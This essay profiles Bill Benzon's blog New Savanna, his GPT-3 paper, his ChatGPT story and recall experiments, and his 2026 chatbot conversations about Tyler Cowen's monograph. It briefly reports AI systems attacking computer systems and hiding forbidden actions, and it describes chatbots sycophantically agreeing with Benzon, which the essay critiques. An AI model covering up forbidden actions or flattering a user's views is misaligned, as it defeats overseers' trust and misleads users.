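# Bill Benzon's blog New Savanna as a public research notebook on AI

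## What is New Savanna, and how do its posts become working papers?

New Savanna is a blog that the literary scholar Bill (William) Benzon has kept since April 2010. He writes about literature, film, music, cognitive science, artificial intelligence (AI) and whatever else interests him. Since 2020, much of what he posts on AI has been about language models, which are programs that can write because they have been trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He uses the blog as a notebook, posting unfinished ideas and returning to them in later posts. He often gathers a series of posts into a working paper, which he puts online without journal review.

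Benzon has a doctorate in literature and came to computing through a poem, Samuel Taylor Coleridge's "Kubla Khan". He got hooked on it in the spring of 1969, as an undergraduate at Johns Hopkins University. Three years later it had become "the standard against which I measured my understanding of the human mind", he wrote in a 2023 essay that Victor Mair excerpted in *Hallucinations*, a post on the linguistics group blog Language Log. He was drawn to the poem's form, where he found an elaborate symmetry in the arrangement of words and syllables. It looked to him like the product of some computation, and he went to graduate school to find out what the computation was.

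Benzon enrolled in English at the State University of New York at Buffalo, but in the mid-1970s he joined the research group of David Hays, a computational linguist. In 1976 he published a partial model of a Shakespeare sonnet as a network of linked concepts. The same year, he and Hays described in print an imagined computer engine that would read a literary text and that scholars could then examine to see what it had done. Benzon expected to work with such an engine one day but never did. On his profile page he calls the search for the mechanisms behind "Kubla Khan" a failed mission, then wonders what kind of failure it is to hitch-hike toward Los Angeles and end up on Mars. He has written a general book on music and the mind, *Beethoven's Anvil* (2001), and co-written one on computer visualization.

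The oldest post on the blog, from 14 April 2010, contains only a broken link to a cartoon. Benzon reached 2,500 posts on 14 July 2014, an average of about 1.6 a day. A milestone post on New Savanna (2021) was number 7,500, on 3 May of that year, so he had averaged about two a day since 2014. If he has kept to that pace, the total in December 2026 would be roughly 11,600. Post counts slightly overstate how much writing the blog contains, since many posts are just one photograph, or a link and a few lines.

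In New Savanna's *2500 Posts* (2014), Benzon asked himself how to sum up the blog's contents and answered, "a mix, whatever I want to blog about". In the last week of July 2020, for example, he wrote about the language model GPT-3 nearly every day. His other posts that week covered flowers, graffiti in Hoboken, decision making among spider monkeys, an interview about the Congo, a legal analysis of arrests in Portland and negative interest rates. By December 2023 he was using about 655 topic tags to organize the blog, and he made a working paper out of them. (The paper has 665 in its title and 655 in its text.) None of the ten posts he listed as most popular in May 2021 was about AI.

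### From a comment to a working paper

Benzon was turning posts into papers well before he had language models to write about. By 2014 he had worked through a book by the sociologist Bruno Latour in a series of posts, with graffiti as his test case, and had uploaded the result as a single document. In 2021 he said that most of his working papers begin as blog posts. He usually uploads them to Academia.edu and SSRN, two websites where authors post papers for free download, and often to ResearchGate, then announces them on the blog. A typical announcement, for the tag paper *Categorical Organization in Memory* (2023), has download links, the abstract, the table of contents and the opening pages. He cross-posted it to the forum LessWrong a day later.

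Benzon recorded the steps that led to his first paper on GPT-3 as he took them. On 19 July 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen posted *GPT-3, etc* on Marginal Revolution, the widely read economics blog he runs with Alex Tabarrok. The post is an email from a reader, with a note from Cowen that he did not yet have an opinion of his own. The reader had noticed people using AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3, for purposes outside the game. Given the right prompt (the text a user gives a language model to answer or continue), GPT-3 had reportedly written code and poetry, tutored someone in pharmacology and translated between languages. The reader could imagine future textbooks naming 2020 or 2021 as the year when "preliminary AGI" first emerged (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can deal with problems of any kind).

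Benzon left a long comment, in which he granted that GPT-3 might be a game changer but said that researchers were headed in the wrong direction. He then described a future in which every young child gets their own computer and looks after it like a pet while the two grow up together. He acknowledged that this was a lot for one comment.

He planned to expand the comment into three or four posts and collect those into one working paper. He posted the first numbered instalment on 27 July. "I'm pretty much making this up as I go along", he wrote there, explaining that doing so in public committed him to certain ideas at a certain time, so that he would have something definite to reconsider later. The second instalment followed on 29 July. The third, New Savanna's *A model and its reflection* (2020), came on 31 July and was an interlude that he said was meant to repeat one claim from the second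 and give it time to settle. On 2 August he expanded the second instalment after realizing that he had passed over the difference between general knowledge and memory of particular events.

By then three or four posts were turning into five or six, so Benzon divided the material between two working papers, the first on GPT-3 and the nature of AI, the second on the future. He issued the first, *GPT-3: Waterloo or Rubicon? Here be Dragons*, on 5 August, seventeen days after the comment. In the title, the Rubicon stands for a threshold the field had crossed and Waterloo for a battle it might be unable to win. The instalments became the paper's central sections, with their titles little changed. A week later, in the New Savanna post *Reflections on and current status of my GPT-3 project* (2020), he reported that further reading had confused him for a couple of days and that he now planned three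 more papers instead of one. "There's no telling where a mind will go once it's got the scent", he wrote. He also expanded the comment's vision of the future on New Savanna (2020). In the expanded version, some of the children get curious, look under the "virtual hood" and start tinkering.

Benzon's working papers are works in progress, which he revises after uploading them. The Academia.edu link for the GPT-3 paper leads to a second version. In January 2023 he uploaded a paper on ChatGPT whose title begins *ChatGPT intimates a tantalizing future*. Within a day or two he decided that it lacked a section, and he had a second version up on 28 January. The next morning he looked at the technical literature and concluded that he needed a third. Before writing it, he thought the matter through in a blog post, where he replaced "story grammar", one of the terms he had been relying on, with "story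 trajectory", the path a whole story follows above the level of its sentences. He traced this habit of revision to his student days, when he would see the point of a paper he had written only after handing it in.

Anyone who cites one of these papers should therefore say which version they used and should not treat its terms as settled. Small errors also get through. In the introduction to the GPT-3 paper, Benzon calls Graham Neubig, the computer scientist whose remark prompted the paper's main argument, "Adam" Neubig, although he had the name right in the blog post a week earlier. A journal's copy editor might have caught the error, but journal publication would have taken much longer than seventeen days.

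### The argument of the GPT-3 paper

Benzon starts by asking how GPT-3 could produce output so much like human language when, by any ordinary standard, it did not understand what it wrote. GPT-3 learned from text alone. In terms Benzon borrows from linguistics, it had only signifiers (the written forms of words), without the signifieds (the meanings people attach to those forms) or the things the words refer to.

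The first part of his answer is an old idea, that a word's neighbours carry information about its meaning. Benzon takes it from a 1949 memorandum on machine translation by Warren Weaver, an official at the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver imagined reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. If the word in the hole is "fast", the reader can't tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless", but the meaning becomes clear if the hole is wide enough to show enough words on either side. In the 1960s and 1970s the computer scientist Gerard Salton used a related idea to find documents. He represented each document as a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space, and retrieved the documents whose points lay near the query's point.

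A toy example with invented numbers shows how counting can stand in for meaning. Suppose someone counts how often each of four words appears near "rope" and near "race" in a collection of sentences.

| Word | Times near "rope" | Times near "race" |
|---|---|---|
| moored | 8 | 1 |
| tied | 6 | 2 |
| quick | 1 | 9 |
| fast | 4 | 5 |

Each row can be plotted as a point on graph paper. "Moored" and "tied" are about 2.2 units apart, while "moored" and "quick" are about 10.6 apart, so a program with no information about boats or running has placed the two words for fastening close together. "Fast" falls roughly midway between "moored" and "quick" because its row mixes two meanings. If we count only the sentences in which "fast" occurs near "rope", its point moves toward "moored", which is the effect of Weaver's wider hole in the mask. A model like GPT-3 uses thousands of dimensions rather than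 two, learns its numbers by predicting words instead of tallying them, and adjusts each word's position to the words around it.

Benzon adds the claim that the mind is also such a space. He takes from the linguist Sydney Lamb the view that an item's meaning lies in its relations to other items. Researchers who drew networks of concepts in the 1970s labeled every node, but only for their own convenience. In a real mind, on Lamb's view, a node gets its meaning from its place in the whole network, which connects at its edges to the senses, the muscles and the inner state of the body. Benzon then treats the network as a space with very many dimensions, in which every meaning has a position. He draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who treats concepts geometrically, for what those dimensions might be. For example, a shade of color has a position along the dimensions of hue, brightness and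 saturation, and similar shades lie close together.

Meanings sit in a space of many dimensions, but a text has only one, since words come one after another. A writer therefore traces a path through the space and leaves a string of words behind. Benzon proposes that the order of the words, and the distances between them, depend on how their meanings lie in the space. If so, a program with enough strings could work backward from the order and distances of the words to the layout of the meanings, and he says GPT-3 does this. Neubig had suggested something similar in an online discussion. He thought training on the forms of language might give a model a structure matching that of meaning, so that it would need only a little contact with the world to link the two. In a 2018 working paper, Benzon had already described a computer that "reads" *Heart of Darkness* or *Othello* by sliding a window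 along the text and following its path through a space of meanings.

Benzon calls the last step a Gestalt switch. GPT-3 is a model of a body of texts, and human minds produced those texts, so GPT-3 is also a model of the mind, though a very limited one. He compares it to the plastic ships he built as a boy, which were models of ships even though nobody mistook them for real ones.

The picture of a path through a space is helpful, and Benzon often used it later. The Gestalt switch seems to prove less than he wants. A model of a product is a model of its producer only to the extent that the product preserves the producer's structure, and he had simply assumed in the previous step that strings of words preserve the structure of a mind. He challenged doubters to say what else GPT-3 could be a model of. One could reply that it models the regularities in what millions of people have written, which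 may or may not resemble the layout of any one person's mind. He also confuses two spaces when he describes GPT-3's "high-dimensional parameter space" as the model of mind. The parameters are the 175 billion adjustable numbers that make up the program, whereas words have positions in a different and far smaller space. These objections don't refute the proposal, which Benzon himself labelled speculative and provisional, but they leave it as a way of talking about language models more than a testable theory.

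Benzon expected common sense to stay out of GPT-3's reach, because much of it is knowledge of the physical world, and GPT-3 has no body, no senses, and none of the millions of years of evolution that prepare a human infant for that world. He described it as an artificial brain in a vat. He also thought it static and merely reactive, unable to start anything on its own. To change that, he argued, researchers would have to give it mental models of the kind studied in symbolic AI, the older approach in which people write the concepts and rules by hand. Brian Phillips, one of Hays's students, had built such a system to decide whether stories about drowning were tragic. Its entry for "capsize" contained a scene with a boat, a man in the boat, and the boat turning over. Benzon knew that symbolic AI had collapsed in the 1980s because the coding took too long, the programs needed too much computing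 power, and there was no end to the common sense they had to contain. He wanted to combine it with the newer kind of AI rather than go back to it.

### What became of the warnings

Benzon made his most easily tested prediction a week after the paper came out. He wrote that neither GPT-3 nor any successor would ever rhyme, because rhyme is a matter of sound and the training text has no sound in it. Without rhyme, he argued, there would be no meter and no good literature. He had a point about GPT-3 itself. In the comments at Language Log in April 2023, Alan Wachtel copied out eighteen lines that a program based on GPT-3 had added to "Kubla Khan", and they contain no full end-rhymes. But Wachtel also quoted continuations by ChatGPT that rhyme "morn" with "born" and "wonder" with "thunder", less than three years after Benzon's prediction. Benzon's own theory suggests where he went wrong. Poets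 have been putting "morn" and "born" at the ends of neighbouring lines for centuries, so patterns in which words appear together partly reflect how they sound. In April 2024, under a title that began "At last!", Benzon himself cross-posted some of ChatGPT's imitations of the poem.

Benzon's larger warning, made when he introduced the paper on New Savanna, was about the whole field. He feared that the builders of GPT-3 would "triumphantly walk over the edge of a cliff" and find themselves standing in mid-air. He was thinking of what had happened to machine translation in the mid-1960s and symbolic AI in the mid-1980s. He saw no interest among the builders in the nature of language or mind, and he thought people would have to understand what GPT-3 was doing, and so gain control over it, to get beyond what it could do. He did not think the fall was inevitable, and he did not say when it might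 happen.

He was still making the complaint in 2023, when he told Mair that very clever people with little knowledge of language were building engines that "pump out language by the bucketful". A commenter answered by quoting Fred Jelinek, who founded and managed IBM's speech recognition group: "every time I fire a linguist, recognition accuracy goes up". The joke has a serious point. If programs improve when engineers replace expert knowledge about language with statistics, then ignorance of linguistics doesn't handicap the builders and may even help them.

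Jelinek has so far been right about performance. Developers went on without the theory Benzon asked for, and the field did not collapse. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In 2020, by contrast, GPT-3's admirers were excited that it could hold a conversation about pharmacology. Benzon's point about static and reactive systems has also dated, since Lindsey mentions AI systems that have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People still start such systems, but "merely reactive" no longer describes well what the systems do afterward. Developers built them without having to hand-code entries for words such as "capsize."

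Jelinek's line is about accuracy, though, and Benzon had also asked for understanding and control. He has done better on those points. In the first GPT-3 post he called it "a strange situation" that researchers build a system, the system builds the model, and the researchers cannot see how the model works. Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models. Its main aim used to be a full account of their mechanisms, but over the past year it has moved much of its effort to work that could help with safety within about eighteen months. One reason is Mythos 5.2's impressive ability to think without writing its reasoning down. If a model does more of its thinking this way, people who read its written reasoning will catch fewer problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with Neel Nanda and six others in December 2025,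 describes a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems that the team could try to solve directly.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons in even the largest models can now be understood. The best-known evidence against this came from an older image model, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none in the last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary design faults. When these are fixed, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. If his hypothesis holds up, the models will turn out to be much less opaque than Benzon thought in 2020. Benzon would probably be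 pleased, since in February 2023 he thought the end of their opacity was a more sensible bet than the arrival of AGI. His question about language would remain open, because a list of what each neuron responds to does not explain how the parts of a sentence or a poem fit together.

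## What did the experiments on ChatGPT test, and what did they find?

Benzon started playing with ChatGPT on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released it. He had studied language for most of his life but had never been able to "play with a language engine". He couldn't look inside the program, so he gave it tasks with tight constraints and searched its replies for clues to how it worked. Most of the tasks in early 2023 involved stories. In late summer he began testing how much of certain famous texts ChatGPT could recall. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times, so the results describe the product as it was in its first year.

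### Changing one character

The story experiments follow a procedure Benzon took from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. In *Mythologiques*, his four-volume study of myth, Lévi-Strauss started with one myth, compared it with a similar one, and described the systematic differences between them as a "transformation". He worked through hundreds of myths this way. Benzon could generate variants with ChatGPT rather than having to find them as Lévi-Strauss did. As he explains in the working paper *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering* (2023), he gave ChatGPT a story, asked for a new one with a single change, and then compared the two to see what else had changed.

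Benzon's usual source story was ChatGPT's response to a request for a story about a hero, in which Princess Aurora saves her kingdom from a dragon. In the first of the paper's twelve experiments, he asked ChatGPT for the same story with Prince Harry in her place and allowed any other changes. The labels in the left-hand column are Benzon's. "Donné" is a literary critic's word for the situation a story starts from.

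| Segment | Princess Aurora | Prince Harry |
|---|---|---|
| Donné | Long golden hair, blue eyes, a beautiful singing voice | Short dark hair, green eyes, skill with a sword |
| Disturb | A dragon terrorizes the kingdom | The same, word for word |
| Plan | She travels for days through the snow to its lair | The same, apart from name and pronouns |
| Enact | She sings until the dragon is calm | He fights the dragon and wins |
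| Celebrate | The people hail her as a champion | The people hail him as a champion |

The link between the first segment and the fourth is more interesting than the prince's new hair and eyes, which could be any color. Each hero has a talent at the start and uses it on the dragon later, so when the talent changed, the climax changed too. Benzon calls this coherence, and he tested it by giving his heroes descriptive names without telling ChatGPT to use them. Henry the Eloquent calmed the dragon by talking to it. William the Lazy sent his knights and offered "guidance and support from the safety of his castle".

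Benzon concluded that the amount of change in the story depends roughly on how different the new character is from the old one. He asked for a story about XP-708-DQ without saying who or what that was, and ChatGPT made it a robot. In one version, the kingdom became a galaxy, an alien race replaced the dragon, and the robot crossed asteroid fields to negotiate a peace treaty. When he turned Aurora into a giant chocolate milkshake, a heatwave threatened to melt the desserts, and the knights who had failed against the dragon became ice cream and cakes that could not withstand the heat.

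He is probably right, but the experiments don't isolate that cause. He asked for "the same story" about Harry but "a similar story" about the robot, which left more room for change. ChatGPT also varied from one attempt to the next. In another session XP-708-DQ faced a witch instead of aliens, and a second milkshake faced a volcano. To measure the new hero's effect, one would have to know how much two retellings differ when the hero stays the same, and none of the twelve experiments is a retelling with nothing changed.

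ChatGPT sometimes ignored the change. In one session Benzon rewrote the source story so that the villain was a robot, and ChatGPT replied with a story with no robot. It made the villain a robot only after he moved the robot from the source story to the instruction above it. He suspected that ChatGPT had lost track of which character filled which role, or that earlier exchanges in the session had interfered, but he couldn't tell which.

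### The colorless green idea

The linguist Noam Chomsky made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense. On 17 January 2023 Benzon asked ChatGPT to make a colorless green idea the hero of the Aurora story. It refused, replying that such an idea has no physical properties a story could use. In an earlier session, however, it had accepted the phrase in a poem by John Hollander and responded that the lines had a clear meaning. Benzon suggested in a New Savanna post of 25 January, *There's truth, lies, and there's ChatGPT* (2023), that ChatGPT treated stories and poems as separate "realms of being", with different things allowed in each.

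On 12 February he tried again, and ChatGPT told stories about colorless green ideas. When he asked for a "real" one, with no fairy-tale or science-fiction elements, it wrote about Chomsky's work. Benzon includes both the refusal and the reversal among the dozen surprises in *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023), a working paper that collects his story posts from January and February. He noted that the January refusal came from an earlier version of the program. The reversal suggests that the refusal did not reflect a fundamental limit of the model. OpenAI may have changed the tuning, or ChatGPT may have been capable of either answer all along.

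The last surprise on the list has the same weakness. Benzon spent more than a dozen prompts building a fairy-tale world around a girl named Lily, then introduced a flying saucer. ChatGPT refused to continue because Lily's story had contained no science fiction. But it had already let William the Lazy, who also lived in a fairy-tale kingdom, face calypso-dancing space aliens.

### From the stories to a conjecture

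ChatGPT writes one token at a time, a token being roughly a word. At each step the model works out how probable every possible next token is, and the program picks one. Benzon conjectures that these probabilities are nested on three levels: the whole story, the segment, and the sentence. One could write his idea as

P(next word | kind of story, current segment, sentence so far).

In one line, Harry "approached the dragon and unsheathed his sword". On Benzon's account, the opening has already made this a story about a swordsman, and the Enact segment of that story requires a confrontation. Within that segment, very few words can follow "unsheathed his".

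The conjecture fits the stories, but so does a simpler explanation. Any model of this kind bases its probabilities on all the text so far, so an early mention of sword fighting will make a later "sword" more likely whether or not the model has anything corresponding to a segment. In *ChatGPT: Tantalizing afterthoughts in search of story trajectories* (2023), Benzon says that he named the five segments himself, as an analyst; he did not find them inside ChatGPT. Someone with a downloadable model could test the idea by changing the hero and measuring how much the probabilities change at each word. Abrupt shifts at the boundaries between segments, rather than a gradual drift, would support Benzon's conjecture.

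Benzon also wants to describe ChatGPT on three levels of explanation. The top level is the text it produces, and the bottom level is the transformer, the type of neural network it runs on, which engineers designed. The nested probabilities belong to the middle level. Benzon observed only the text and inferred the middle level from it. He defends this approach with an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who imagines finding a puzzling gadget in an antique shop. Its ring, lever and blade make sense once we realize that it pits olives. Benzon argues that someone who takes a language model apart likewise needs to know what purpose its parts serve.

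He switched from "story grammar" to "story trajectory" for a related reason. A story grammar is a set of rules that programmers write into a system, and nobody had written such rules into ChatGPT. The newer term implies only a path through certain regions of the model's possible states in a certain order.

In March 2023, Benzon argued that ChatGPT has something like a plan for where its story is going, stored in its parameters, even though it picks one word at a time. He made the argument in the comments on *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*, a Language Log post by Victor Mair, where he pointed out that people also speak one word at a time and usually have some idea of how the sentence will end. A commenter called DJL replied that the model only continues strings of words, and that any planning must come from scripts and filters that OpenAI had put on top of it. Another,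 Chester Draws, credited the people who wrote the fairy tales, nearly all of which end happily. Benzon agreed that the pattern ultimately came from them, but he wanted to know how the program kept to it.

One of ChatGPT's stories is evidence against the idea that it plans them very thoroughly. In the story, Jack steals a giant's treasure, lives happily ever after on the proceeds, and learns that it is better to be cautious than greedy. A commenter named George noticed that this moral doesn't match the plot.

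Better evidence came two years later from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it wrote rhyming couplets. Features representing possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to a different rhyme. This doesn't confirm Benzon's three nested levels, because a line of verse is much shorter than a story and Claude is a different model. But it does show he was right on the narrower point that a model can plan ahead while producing one word at a time.

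### Asking for the same thing many times

By mid-March 2023 Benzon had more than 300 stories, many of them from four prompts that he reused. The simplest was "Tell me a story", and the others asked for a story about a hero, a realistic story and a true story. In February he had decided to repeat these prompts from time to time as a calibration, to see how ChatGPT's answers held up over the months. His records differ on the third prompt, which asks for a "real" story in *Stories by ChatGPT* and a "realistic" one in his Language Log comment. The difference could matter, since "real" can also mean "true".

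The first two prompts nearly always produced fairy tales, and every one ended happily. The third produced stories whose events could physically happen. The fourth produced stories about real people, and the pilot Sully Sullenberger and the education activist Malala Yousafzai both appeared repeatedly. Benzon checked only that the people in these stories existed, so his results don't show how accurate the stories were.

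With the true stories, earlier requests in a session did affect the length of later stories. ChatGPT usually told true stories in one paragraph. When Benzon asked for some from earlier centuries, it wrote several paragraphs for each, and when he returned to Yousafzai in the same session, her story was longer too. This gave him reason to compare stories told in one session with stories told in separate ones.

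He did so on the morning of 13 October 2023, using the one-word prompt "story". He collected ten stories in a single session and then ten more, each in a new session, expecting more variety in the first group. Two of the first ten protagonists were called Elara, compared with five of the second ten. Benzon's introduction described this as a quick and dirty assessment that needed confirming, but his abstract reported the greater variety as a finding. The introduction's caution is more appropriate, because randomly shuffling the seven Elaras among the twenty stories would put two or fewer in the first group about 17 percent of the time.

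The pattern across all twenty stories is much stronger. In nineteen, a protagonist in a magical world goes out exploring and comes home with something that benefits the community. The exception has no magic. In it, a girl named Lily meets an artist in a city, and they make chalk drawings and teach other people to do the same. Lily also goes out, learns something and passes it on. Benzon took this pattern to be ChatGPT's prototypical story, an abstraction from all the stories in its training text. He acknowledged that OpenAI's later tuning for conversation had probably affected it. His experiment can't separate the effects of the training text from those of the tuning, because he tested only the tuned product.

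A much larger study also found a standard plot. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, used OpenAI's model gpt-4o-mini to generate 11,850 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries and 50 with no nationality. Typically, someone lives in or returns to a small town whose people are losing touch with their traditions, and revives the town by organizing a festival or something similar. The plot stays much the same across countries, with almost no romance, though the Norwegian stories have fjords and the Palestinian ones have olive trees.

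Benzon's heroes go out and bring back something new, while the heroes in Rettberg and Wigers's stories tend to restore something old. The two experiments used different models, prompts and requested lengths, so we can't say which of these explains the difference. Both sets of stories end with a better-off community, and in both a single model repeated one plot far more often than human authors would. When Rettberg and Wigers read the stories closely, they found that the same kinds of content kept recurring after the first ten from a country. So twenty stories may well have been enough for Benzon to spot a prototype, though they were too few for comparing names.

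Rettberg and Wigers treat this sameness as a form of bias that could wear away cultural differences if people around the world write with such tools. They also borrow the critic Hannes Bajohr's idea of "surface narration", in which each sentence follows from the last but the whole lacks coherence. Benzon, by contrast, thinks his experiments reveal coherence. His best evidence is the link between a hero's talent and the way the hero beats the dragon, although a link between two paragraphs of a very short story shows only modest coherence.

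### Fragments of famous texts

Benzon began the memory experiments by giving ChatGPT the phrase "To be or not to be", and it returned the whole of Hamlet's soliloquy. In *What must be the case that ChatGPT would have memorized "To be..."* (2023), he reasoned that the speech must have occurred many times in the training text for the model to reproduce it exactly. He contrasted it with the 1889 flood in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, where he grew up, which ChatGPT described twice in different words. He then asked about a Dizzy Gillespie concert that he had written about online, and got nothing useful. He called these three cases fixed strings, ensembles and ghosts. The last category has the weakest support, because he could only assume that his account of the concert had been in the training text.

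Next he tried fragments of the soliloquy, with a new session for each. In *To be or not* (2023) he reports thirteen, four from the beginnings of lines and nine from the middle. ChatGPT connected all four beginnings with *Hamlet*, although it completed "That flesh is heir to" with a line Shakespeare never wrote. It did not recognize most of the fragments from the middle, including "make cowards of us all", but when Benzon added "does" to the start of that fragment, it recognized the speech and quoted nearly all of it. Benzon counts two successes among the nine, but his transcript has three if we include the fragment with "does" added.

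Benzon was more systematic with Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. For *Entry points into the memory stream* (2023), he chose twelve fragments of three kinds and again opened a new session for each. I added the word counts in this table by counting the words in the fragments he printed.

| Kind of fragment | Example | Average length | ChatGPT named the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a sentence | "Now we are engaged in a great civil war" | 7.5 words | 4 of 4 |
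| Whole phrase from inside a sentence | "we take increased devotion" | 6.25 words | 3 of 4 |
| String that cuts across phrases | "long endure. We are" | 3.75 words | 0 of 4 |

Benzon concluded that ChatGPT recognizes grammatically whole phrases better than broken ones. But his broken fragments were also the shortest, and three or four ordinary words are hard for a program to identify, whatever their grammar. "We take increased devotion" supports his conclusion, since ChatGPT identified it even though it has only four words. The *Hamlet* fragments are evidence against it, because ChatGPT missed "native hue of resolution", which is a complete phrase, and recognized "country from whose bourn", which breaks off in the middle of a clause. How distinctive a fragment is, and how often people quote it, may matter as much as its grammar.

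For three of the four broken fragments, Benzon told ChatGPT that the words came from a very well-known speech, and it then named the Gettysburg Address each time. He thought this suggested that a vague hint was enough for ChatGPT to find the source. But the Gettysburg Address is a good guess for almost any famous American speech, and he did not try the same hint with a fragment from another speech.

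ChatGPT sometimes identified the speech but misplaced the phrase within it. It said that "It is for us the living" opened the address, when the phrase comes well into the final paragraph. For two of the whole phrases Benzon gave it, it quoted the speech's closing words, which did not contain the phrase. Benzon inferred that identifying a text and locating a passage in it are separate operations. This seems to me the most secure result of the series, because the errors are visible in the replies and do not depend on how one sorts the fragments.

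Benzon looked to human memory for an explanation of the pattern. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a woman in a Swazi court who could tell the magistrate how she got a blow on the head only by recounting her whole day from dawn. Benzon, who plays jazz trumpet, has a similar experience when he plays by ear and gets lost in a tune, because he may have to go back to the beginning. He suggested that ChatGPT has an associative memory, in which a part can call up the whole, and he pointed to older models of memory based on holograms as a place to start. A more ordinary explanation may be that people usually quote speeches from the start of a sentence, so the training text probably contains many more quotations that begin there.

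Benzon gathered these posts into a working paper, the second part of a series on ChatGPT's "discursive competence", and included every prompt and reply in an appendix. He usually recorded the date or the version of ChatGPT too. Readers can't rerun the tests on the 2023 program, but they can recount the *Hamlet* fragments or measure the Gettysburg ones, and so catch problems they couldn't see in a summary of the results.

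## How has Benzon used chatbots as partners in reading and writing?

In 2023 Benzon used ChatGPT mostly as a subject for experiments. By 2026 he was also discussing his ideas with it and with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and publishing the conversations on New Savanna. The best example is a series about an online monograph by Tyler Cowen. Cowen's 2020 post on GPT-3 had prompted the comment that grew into Benzon's GPT-3 paper.

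Cowen's *The Marginal Revolution* (2026) recounts the history of marginalism, which explains something's value by what one more unit of it is worth. Diamonds cost more than water, for instance, even though we need water to live, because most people have so much water that another glass is worth little to them. Economists have reasoned this way since the 1870s, but Cowen expects the approach to dwindle as economists turn to machine learning. One of his examples is a model of asset prices with 360,000 parameters that make no intuitive sense to anyone. The monograph comes with an AI assistant, and its web page invites readers to question the assistant about the text and use it to challenge Cowen's claims.

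### The first reaction

Benzon posted *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* on 27 March 2026, after reading the first few pages and the fourth and last chapter of Cowen's book. Cowen writes that the builders of language models mostly ignored linguists, yet came up with new ways of understanding language. Benzon asked a chatbot how a language model could be a way of understanding language when nobody understands how the models work. The chatbot defended Cowen at first, then suggested that the models were "more telescope than Newtonian mechanics", since a telescope shows us more without explaining what we see. Benzon pointed out that this was a much weaker claim than Cowen's, and the chatbot replied, "You're absolutely right". When he added that Cowen seemed to have given up on understanding the world and to be waiting for the machines to take over, it called this "not entirely unfair".

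The assistant suggested the telescope, which improved Benzon's objection. He himself had called GPT-3 a model of the mind in 2020, but he had also complained that researchers couldn't see how it worked.

Benzon had not planned a series. A copy of the post saved that day has no series label in its title, while New Savanna's later copy has the same text and the label "[Marginal Revolution Notes #1]", so he must have added the label afterwards. Later titles shorten it to MR. The number is roughly a post's place in the series, and letters distinguish posts on the same topic, so MR-3a is the first post under number three. The numbers don't always follow the dates, since MR 5 came out two days before MR-3c. MR-AUX marks what Benzon describes as supplementary material, and he also used it for a planning note, New Savanna's *The plan for completing my marginalism discussion* (2026).

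### Cultural ranks

Benzon decided to continue partly because Cowen's history gave him a case study for cultural ranks, the theory he had developed with David Hays. They proposed that cultures pass through successive ranks, or levels of thinking, each built on a new technique for handling information. At each rank, people can examine what earlier thinkers had used without examining. New Savanna's *Botanical classification and the theory of evolution* (2026) is Benzon's fullest illustration of the theory and follows ideas about living things through four ranks.

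| Rank | Built on | Ideas about living things | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech | Words for trees, vines, fish and birds, but generally none for "plant" or "animal" | |
| 2 | Writing | Aristotle's ordering of plants, animals and humans | Ptolemy's astronomy |
| 3 | Arithmetic calculation | Linnaeus's classification of plants | Newton's physics, supply and demand |
| 4 | Computation | Darwin's explanation of why species fall into nested groups | Thermodynamics, marginalism |

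The fourth row looks odd, because Darwin published in 1859 and the marginalists in the 1870s, long before electronic computers. Benzon answers that Rank 4 began to emerge in the late 19th century and consolidated around computing in the 20th. That is possible, but such loose dates make the theory hard to test.

He classed marginalism as a Rank 4 idea in a New Savanna post of 28 March, *Marginalism is a Rank 4 idea, along with thermodynamics and biological evolution* (2026). This time he used his own Claude account. He uploaded Cowen's book, referred Claude to his paper with Hays, explained that the timing suggested Rank 4, and asked, "Is my intuition valid?" Claude replied that it was, arguing that earlier economists had taken supply and demand curves as given, while the marginalists asked what gives the curves their shape. It concluded that "the timing confirms it".

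Benzon had based his hunch on the timing, so Claude was offering him his own evidence as confirmation. The history in Claude's argument is also shaky. Adam Smith drew no supply and demand curves, and they became standard only after Alfred Marshall's textbook of 1890, nearly twenty years after the marginalists' breakthrough. Claude mentioned that Cowen derives supply and demand from marginalism, but dismissed this as logical rather than historical order. Benzon let the argument stand. He told a reader who asked about the future of economics that he didn't know enough economics to have a serious opinion, so he was also badly placed to catch such a mistake.

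An exchange about Newton gives more reason for doubt. In *Claude's further observations about evolution*, a New Savanna side post of 9 June 2026, Claude offered Newton's theory of gravitation as an example of a Rank 4 achievement. When Benzon told it that Newton was Rank 3, Claude agreed at once and explained why Newton's work was Rank 3 "at its most powerful". If Claude can argue fluently for either rank, its agreement about marginalism is very weak evidence.

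### Late compared with what?

By 29 March Benzon had read the first two chapters and started the third, in which Cowen asks why economics developed so late. In the New Savanna post *Welcome to Reality, Tyler; the AI’s got your number* (2026, labelled MR-3a), Benzon asks what it was late relative to. At twelve, he could add columns of long numbers, and he bets that Thomas Aquinas could not. Benzon had learned the Indo-Arabic numerals, which reached Europe only in the 13th century. He argues that ideas have prerequisites, and that anyone who studies how concepts build on one another will be much less puzzled that economics developed late. He also thinks Cowen had long assumed that the world is simple underneath and was only now finding out otherwise. Benzon and Hays had rejected that assumption in a 1990 article.

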